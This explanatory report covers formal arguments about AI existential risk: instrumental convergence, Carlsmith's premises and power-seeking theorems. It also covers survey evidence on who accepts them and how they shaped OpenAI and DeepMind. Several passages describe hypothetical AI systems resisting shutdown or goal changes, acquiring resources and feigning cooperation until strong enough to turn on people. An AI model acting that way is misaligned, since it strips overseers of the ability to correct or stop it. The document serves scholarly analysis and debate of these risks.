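# How formal arguments about AI existential risk influence policy and industry decisions

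## What are the formal arguments, and what would count as influence?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state exactly why this might happen. Some wrote short philosophical theses, some wrote numbered arguments with a probability for each premise, and some proved theorems. Several heads of AI companies have since publicly endorsed the worry. It is harder to establish whether the arguments have changed what companies and governments do. The answer depends partly on what the arguments claim and partly on what counts as evidence of influence.

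Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found people on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. They propose keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. The wider definition above follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. It fits the arguments better because most of them conclude that humans could permanently lose power, and some humans might survive that.

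Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and alignment research is the study of how to do that. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A formal argument here is one whose premises and inference are explicit enough that a reader can point to the step they reject, whether or not it contains mathematics. People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, but the formal arguments mostly concern systems that pursue goals of their own.

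### Why a harmless goal might not make a harmless machine

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", even if no designer put them in, because they come with the competent pursuit of almost any goal.

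In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2012) divided the reasoning into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This narrow definition gives him an answer to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would recognise what is right and act on it. He can grant that moral facts exist, and even that they move anyone who fully understands them, because a system might plan superbly and still lack that understanding. The thesis is a claim about which goals are possible and does not predict which ones developers will actually produce.

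The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

His running example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It places no value on its own existence, but it can't calculate if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to resist being given a different goal, because it would then calculate fewer digits. More hardware means more digits, so there is no natural point at which it would stop acquiring hardware. Even a goal that looks bounded may not help much, because an agent built to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck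 the count.

Bostrom therefore warns that such an agent might cooperate with people while cooperation produced the most digits, then turn on them once it expected destroying them to produce more. So its cooperation while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do when it is strong.

He adds several qualifications. Acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without advanced technology, rival agents complicate the reasoning in ways he says nobody fully understands, and an agent may sometimes have good reason to change its own goals. He concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence would leave human interests alone, but this conclusion doesn't specify how likely harm is.

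### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), writing at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate model of what would follow from gaining power over people.

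| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
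| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10 per cent, without giving a new figure for each premise.

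Most of the reduction comes from premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release and that systems able to fake good behaviour might be uncommon, though competition and misjudgement could still put bad systems into use. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Humanity has a lot of room to respond between that and total disempowerment, and he did not assume the damage would spread that far. He still thought the outlook was dire for a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage.

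He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and gave reasons they could be too low or too high. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to lower the product. A catastrophe could also occur even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of this kind of event. However, most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which may have raised his estimates.

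The format is useful mainly because it shows which premises people disagree about. A reader who assigns 80 per cent to premise 3 and leaves the others unchanged gets a total of about 10 per cent. One who thinks that progress since 2021 has made premise 1 nearly certain gets about 8 per cent. Someone who believes that people would contain any failure long before it became global can cut premise 5 to a twentieth and get well below 1 per cent, without disputing any of Bostrom's argument.

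### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom's claim that power helps achieve most goals rests on examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn reward. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy here is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

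They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either remain or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The second state has more power because having a choice raises the reward the agent can expect, even before its goal is known.

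The proof relies on a symmetry, which a toy case illustrates. Suppose a robot must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Switched off" gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. More generally, if shutdown is best under some reward function, swapping its reward with room A's gives a reward function under which room A is best. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favors avoiding it. With a thousand possible end states and no ties, shutdown is optimal in one of every thousand orderings.

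Turner and colleagues prove this for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, and illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states reachable. Most possible reward functions over the game's states, including ones unrelated to its score, therefore make it optimal not to die immediately.

The theorem establishes less about the systems companies train than the paper's title suggests. It covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal. It starts from a reward function and the policy that maximises it, and does not address whether training yields such a policy. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge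 this, but respond that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to write down.

Another gap is between seeking power and causing harm. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent's pursuit of power takes power away from others. They also construct a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is a detour for most goals, and they state explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

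A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. This answers one objection, but the counting problem remains because the settings a developer picks may not produce the behavior that most settings do.

Philosophers disagree about how much the formal results show. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that the claim of instrumental convergence contains some truth but has limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) are more sceptical.

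### What a decision-maker would still have to add

Taken at face value, the arguments support different practical responses. Omohundro's supports research, because people need to know how to counteract drives that would otherwise appear. The theorem also supports research, because it implies that an off switch is a weak safety plan for a highly capable agent. Bostrom's supports caution, above all about treating a record of good behaviour as a guarantee.

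Carlsmith's premises suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Alignment research addresses premise 3, and restraint in deployment addresses premise 4. Coordination between companies or countries could affect both deployment and the chances of correcting a failure, but he was pessimistic about achieving it. He recommended none of these, writing that what people should do about the risk "is a further question".

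None of the arguments implies a halt without further premises. The mathematician Häggström (2025) wants AI companies to stop taking the risk, so he has to supply some of these premises in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. One is a level of acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which they would still go ahead. He puts his own at 2 per cent, on the grounds that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström thinks the current risk is in double digits.

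Häggström also shows how hard it is to set a threshold for acceptable risk. If each new model carried a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly under one half. Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which sounds like too many for a single product. He does not treat this calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

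He also argues for democratic consent by the population as a whole, because giving every person a veto, as medical ethics does for a patient, would stop almost any large engineering project. He places the burden of proof on developers, who should show that a model is safe before they release it. If critics had to show that it was unsafe instead, uncertainty about its safety would become a reason to carry on.

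These premises alone don't justify a halt, which would also have to reduce the risk and do more good than harm. Two executives might both accept Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate and Aaronson's threshold but disagree about what stopping would achieve. One believes that the risk would fall if her company stopped, which gives her a reason to stop. The other believes that less careful rivals would take the lead, which gives him a reason to keep building and spend more on safety. A company's actions alone therefore don't show whether its leaders accept the case for existential risk. They might accept it and keep training larger models, or stop because the company ran out of money.

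### How research enters decisions

The American scholar Carol Weiss spent decades studying how officials use research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out her later classification, which this section simplifies to three kinds of use. Direct use, which Weiss called instrumental, means that research settles a particular choice. A company that tested its models for resistance to shutdown because of Bostrom's argument would be using it directly. Conceptual use means that research changes how people see a problem. For example, an official who had thought only of faulty products might start to think of AI as something people could lose control of. Tactical use means citing research to support a choice already made.

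Direct use is uncommon. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 article, lists what it requires, including a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear and powerful findings that arrive at the right moment, and no clash with strong political interests. The National Research Council reports an estimate that programmes backed by evidence made up less than 0.2 per cent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011, but it also names exceptions, such as the formula that turns census results into seats in Congress.

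By these standards, arguments about existential risk seem unlikely to be used directly. They concern an event without precedent, their probabilities are contested, and acting on them could be very expensive for powerful companies. Conceptual use seems more likely. In a 1977 article quoted in Kappan, an education magazine, Weiss wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to problems. She did not assume that this made them wiser. Partial or mistaken ideas spread the same way as good ones, so a wrong argument can also change how a government thinks.

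One of Weiss's surveys is relevant to whether people who accept a warning then act on it. According to the notes of a talk she gave (MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*), she showed mental health officials, administrators and researchers summaries of 50 studies and asked which they would be likely to rely on. To her surprise, studies that challenged existing policy scored well. But people valued them for unsettling their thinking, and wanted time to reconsider before doing anything differently.

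### Telling influence from coincidence

The National Research Council warns that the boundaries between the three kinds of use blur, and that officials themselves probably could not say which kind they were making. Claims of influence therefore need tests that rely on more than stated motives.

One test is a documented link, meaning a policy text, a set of minutes or credible testimony that connects the argument to the decision. This is the easiest test to apply, but also the most likely to give a false positive, because tactical use is well documented. It may also miss conceptual use, since people seldom cite the sources that shaped how they see the world.

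The argument must also have reached the decision-makers before they decided. Timing can rule out influence, but it does little to establish it, as Weiss's study of DARE illustrates. In this programme, American police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that it made pupils no less likely to use drugs later, yet districts kept it, partly because they liked the contact between children and police. About eight years after the first evaluation, many districts were cutting it back or dropping it. Weiss gave the research some of the credit, but teenage drug use was also no longer the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, and the order of events alone cannot separate the two causes.

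The remaining question is what would probably have happened without the argument. Nobody can observe this directly, but useful evidence includes earlier drafts of a policy, the behaviour of similar organisations that never encountered the argument, and the strength of rival explanations such as commercial pressure or a recent accident. The answer will usually be a matter of degree, because an argument may bring a decision forward by a year or change its wording even if the decision would have been made anyway.

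The tests can give conflicting results, as this invented case shows. A frontier developer announces in March that it will release no model until outside testers have checked whether it resists shutdown. The announcement cites Bostrom, and minutes show that safety staff presented his argument to the board the previous November, so the decision passes the documentation and timing tests. In January, however, the developer's largest customer, a bank, had made the same check a condition of renewing its contract, and in April a rival whose board had never discussed the argument adopted an identical rule to keep the same bank as a customer. The developer would probably have adopted the rule without Bostrom's argument, so the decision fails the counterfactual test and the citation looks tactical. But if the bank's risk officer wrote the condition after reading Bostrom, the argument did shape the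 rule, through someone who doesn't appear in the developer's records.

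## Who accepts the arguments, and what reasons do others give for rejecting them?

The simplest explanation for inaction is that decision-makers don't find the arguments convincing. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand has little reason to slow down a profitable industry. If most decision-makers think this way, competition and politics may explain little of the inaction.

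### Researchers and company leaders

Many AI researchers take the risk seriously, though most don't think catastrophe is likely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The median matches Carlsmith's original estimate, but a researcher can reach 5 per cent without relying on his premises.

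Several company leaders sound more worried than the median researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His figure includes harm done by people and governments as well as by the models, so it isn't an estimate of loss of control alone.

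Some of their staff go further. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both chose to speak publicly, and their colleagues may be less worried.

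Answers also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and by Carlsmith's calculation that is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. An expert could expect several catastrophes of this size and still reject the case for existential risk.

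*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. While 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Saying that researchers should be concerned is therefore weak evidence of accepting any particular argument.

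The respondents disagreed about the premises. About half expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop self-preservation drives, while 37 per cent thought future AI would be tools without goals of their own. About 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

Few respondents knew the literature well. In Field's detailed results, 21 per cent knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract instead gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Since half the sample expected self-preservation drives, some respondents must have accepted Omohundro's conclusion without knowing the term for it.

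Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety. In Kestin and Soares's audience, by contrast, people who had read a lot about the subject started out no more worried than those who had read little.

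### Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

A better test is to present people with the arguments and see whether their views change. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could probably have detected only a large effect.

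The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer exchange, over eight weeks in 2023, between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median worried participant spent 31.

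| Median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Almost all the change in estimates came from the worried group, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result.

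The sceptics also expected powerful AI. Their median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that AI systems would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88 per cent. The two groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In Carlsmith's terms, they agreed on premise 1 and disagreed mainly on premises 3 and 5. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

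The sceptics also tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting, but said that real demonstrations would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. That average covers both possible answers, so an alarming result could have a larger effect on the sceptics.

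The arguments did not persuade skilled forecasters in 80 hours, which is some evidence that they are weak. However, superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The organisers also chose people who already disagreed strongly, who are presumably among the hardest to persuade.

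People new to the subject appear easier to persuade. In March 2026 Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and raised counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after the talk, and matched the answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI development continued largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

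The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the second survey came immediately afterwards, so any lasting effect was probably smaller than the measured shift. But most politicians are more like the newcomers than the superforecasters, so persuasion is more realistic in government than the institute's exchange alone would suggest.

### Worry and willingness to act among the public

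Warnings about existential risk also affect public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In the two experiments that measured it, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than such a catastrophe.

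*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness to act rather than agreement. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average score, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

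This method produces a ranking, so it doesn't show whether the existential messages would have moved people who had seen nothing else. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also affected the results. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. Trippenbach and colleagues work on AI risk communication and recommend campaigning on everyday harms, which the result supports. Still, the result fits polls they report, in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI but rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. A politician who reads those polls can reasonably conclude that few votes depend on the subject.

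### Legislators and officials

Most results from surveys of legislators and officials concern AI in general. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in the United States and received responses from 129 legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022. They asked about topics such as regulation and the trade-off between human rights and innovation. A YouGov poll of British MPs, in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), found that 44 per cent were optimistic about AI and only 23 per cent were confident that they understood its implications.

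Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from everything else that happened that year, including the public warnings that followed its release. But the officials' main worries were surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

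*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closest to measuring acceptance of the arguments themselves. It covered 111 people in national security, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million or more people by 2050. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Sixty-one per cent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

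The ten million deaths in that last figure would be about 0.1 per cent of humanity, far short of extinction, and the respondents' most common concern was people misusing AI. The institute also sought out people who already deal with the technology. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive as saying that 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, supported the survey.

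Attempts to persuade legislators directly also provide evidence. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in December 2024. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 had signed the group's statement by May 2026, and that nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment's two co-writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. It also doesn't compare these politicians with any who weren't briefed, and those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't.

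The signatures show that a small team can win support from politicians quickly, but not that the politicians accept a formal argument. The statement notes that scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise security, and calls for binding regulation. A politician could sign it out of trust in the experts. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare a January 2026 speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He began it with warnings from the head of MI5, Nobel Prize winners and AI company chiefs. ControlAI also reaches mostly backbenchers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI and at least 530 on AI for the industry and its supporters.

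### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some people who know the arguments still reject them, or reject them as a basis for policy. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of AI existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, but no such record exists for extinction caused by AI. There is also no established theory for calculating the risk, as there is for calculating an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check their accuracy on events this rare.

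The Forecasting Research Institute's results support them. After weeks of discussion, the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent lies between the two medians, so a government that adopted it would go ahead or stop depending on which group's estimate it used.

One reply is that a government can't avoid making a judgement. If it does nothing because the numbers are unreliable, it is acting as though the risk were small enough to ignore, and unreliable numbers don't support that either.

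This reply works better for some policies than for others. Testing models for dangerous abilities may be worthwhile even if the risk is one in a thousand, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour measures that help across a wide range of estimates. A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify at one in a thousand than at one in five. Their objection is therefore strongest against the most burdensome proposals, because those depend most on the risk estimate.

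In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp raise a related objection about false precision. They object to multiplying a small, subjective probability of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, because the product will outweigh every present concern, including human rights violations, however speculative the probability. They add that the mathematics only looks neutral, because it favours harms that are easy to count over values such as dignity and justice.

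This is a fair criticism of some longtermist reasoning, which gives overriding weight to the far future. But the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths. An emphasis on rights doesn't clearly favour continuing AI development either, given Häggström's argument that the population should have to consent.

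Müller and Spielkamp also complain that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as inevitable when it is a choice. Some company leaders do talk this way, but the formal arguments are conditional. Carlsmith, for example, was far from certain of his first two premises.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that AI will transform society gradually. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked before they could benefit. On this view, people will have time to notice and correct failures, and can keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They regard a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system as speculative, and would rather make society resilient than organise policy around preventing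 such a takeover.

In Carlsmith's terms, this is a reason to give premise 5 a very low probability. The sceptical forecasters started from a similar assumption, that the world usually changes slowly.

The best reply is that even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, a developer can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training, long before a hospital or a bank starts using it. If loss of control began inside a developer, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. Which side is right depends on how fast capabilities grow within companies and how well ordinary safeguards work against systems that try to get around them. Both are empirical questions whose answers could change as models improve.

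### The charge of distraction

Other critics object less to the reasoning than to the attention it receives. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Some add that such talk benefits AI companies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks.

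The charge is about priorities, so even if it is true, it doesn't show that the risk is small. It also rests on the assumption that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Hoes and Gilardi tested this assumption and found no consistent evidence for it. In their second experiment, people who read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

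That is good evidence about how headlines affect the public in the short term, but it doesn't settle what happens in a ministry or charitable foundation, where staff time and money are limited and one programme can displace another. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, answer this version of the distraction argument with examples from legislation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, helps with discrimination but may do little about existential risk.

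### Human error and the chance to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues examine two further arguments that critics make in the media. The first is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, malice or belief in hype. These critics conclude that there is little need to study takeover by a superintelligence, since there are already good reasons to guard against those failings.

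They reply that the critics' claim depends on what "human failing" means. If it means something specific, such as recklessness by one company, some disasters may not involve it, since several research teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. If it covers every decision that turns out badly, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide where to direct effort. Even then, finding out which mistakes matter most might require studying the takeover scenarios that the critics want to set aside.

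The second argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. People would have to build a superintelligence, automate the economy that sustains it and give it access to weapons, and they could refuse at each step or switch it off at the end. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are unpromising, because a system that surpasses people at planning and persuasion could obtain resources without human consent. Turner's theorem also suggests that the system would tend to avoid being switched off, at least if it is an optimal agent.

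The earlier opportunities exist, but they don't count against the case for acting. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause can be read as an attempt to use one of them. Pinker's advice protects people only if everyone able to build such a machine follows it, and several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

### How much inaction disagreement explains

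Disagreement plausibly explains much government inaction. Many officials feel poorly informed, voters give the subject low priority, and experts who have studied it closely can differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the risk. A minister who declines to impose a costly halt on this evidence may think that the risk is low, or that no one knows how large it is, rather than accept the argument and ignore it.

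It explains much less about OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman and Amodei have described the danger at least as strongly as the median researcher does, yet their companies continue to train more capable models. They could be exaggerating, but if they privately thought the risk was low, it would be odd to hide that from customers and investors. The attitude studies don't help much here either, because they measure what people believe about the risk, not what they think would happen if they stopped developing AI.

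The national security survey shows a similar gap between belief and action. The institute found strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation among respondents, but says this has not led to broad public calls for it. Elon Musk is a clearer example. He has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but is building it anyway at xAI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes this decision to a belief that others would build it without him.

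## How did the arguments shape the companies that build AI?

Musk's reason for building AI at xAI was that others would do it without him. Altman had already used the same argument when he proposed OpenAI in 2015, and Amodei gives a version of it to explain why he and his colleagues founded Anthropic. If these accounts are true, the arguments about existential risk changed the industry a great deal by persuading worried people to build the technology themselves. But founders of AI companies also have ordinary motives, such as ambition, money and scientific curiosity, any of which might have been enough.

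### What the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had read

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had already discussed the dangers of building very intelligent machines in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which was about how to define and measure machine intelligence. Bostrom's 2012 paper came too late to influence the founding, but earlier versions of the worry were already circulating.

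The evidence that DeepMind's founding depended on the arguments about AI risk is weaker. Hassabis had designed computer games and studied neuroscience, and both he and Legg wanted to understand intelligence, which was reason enough to start the company. Concern about risk may have affected the terms on which the company operated more than whether it was founded. Press reports in 2014 said that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google.

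The evidence on OpenAI is much better, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sets out his two theses at length. Musk did so on Twitter that August, and Altman did so in the February 2015 blog post that contains his "greatest threat" remark. Altman also repeated the core of the instrumental convergence argument in that post.

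Three months later, on 25 May, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. By late June the project's mission was to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

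OpenAI therefore passes the tests of documentation and timing. However, much of what its founders feared was different from what Bostrom had described. Their emails are often about who would control powerful AI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the control he was demanding could make him the dictator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

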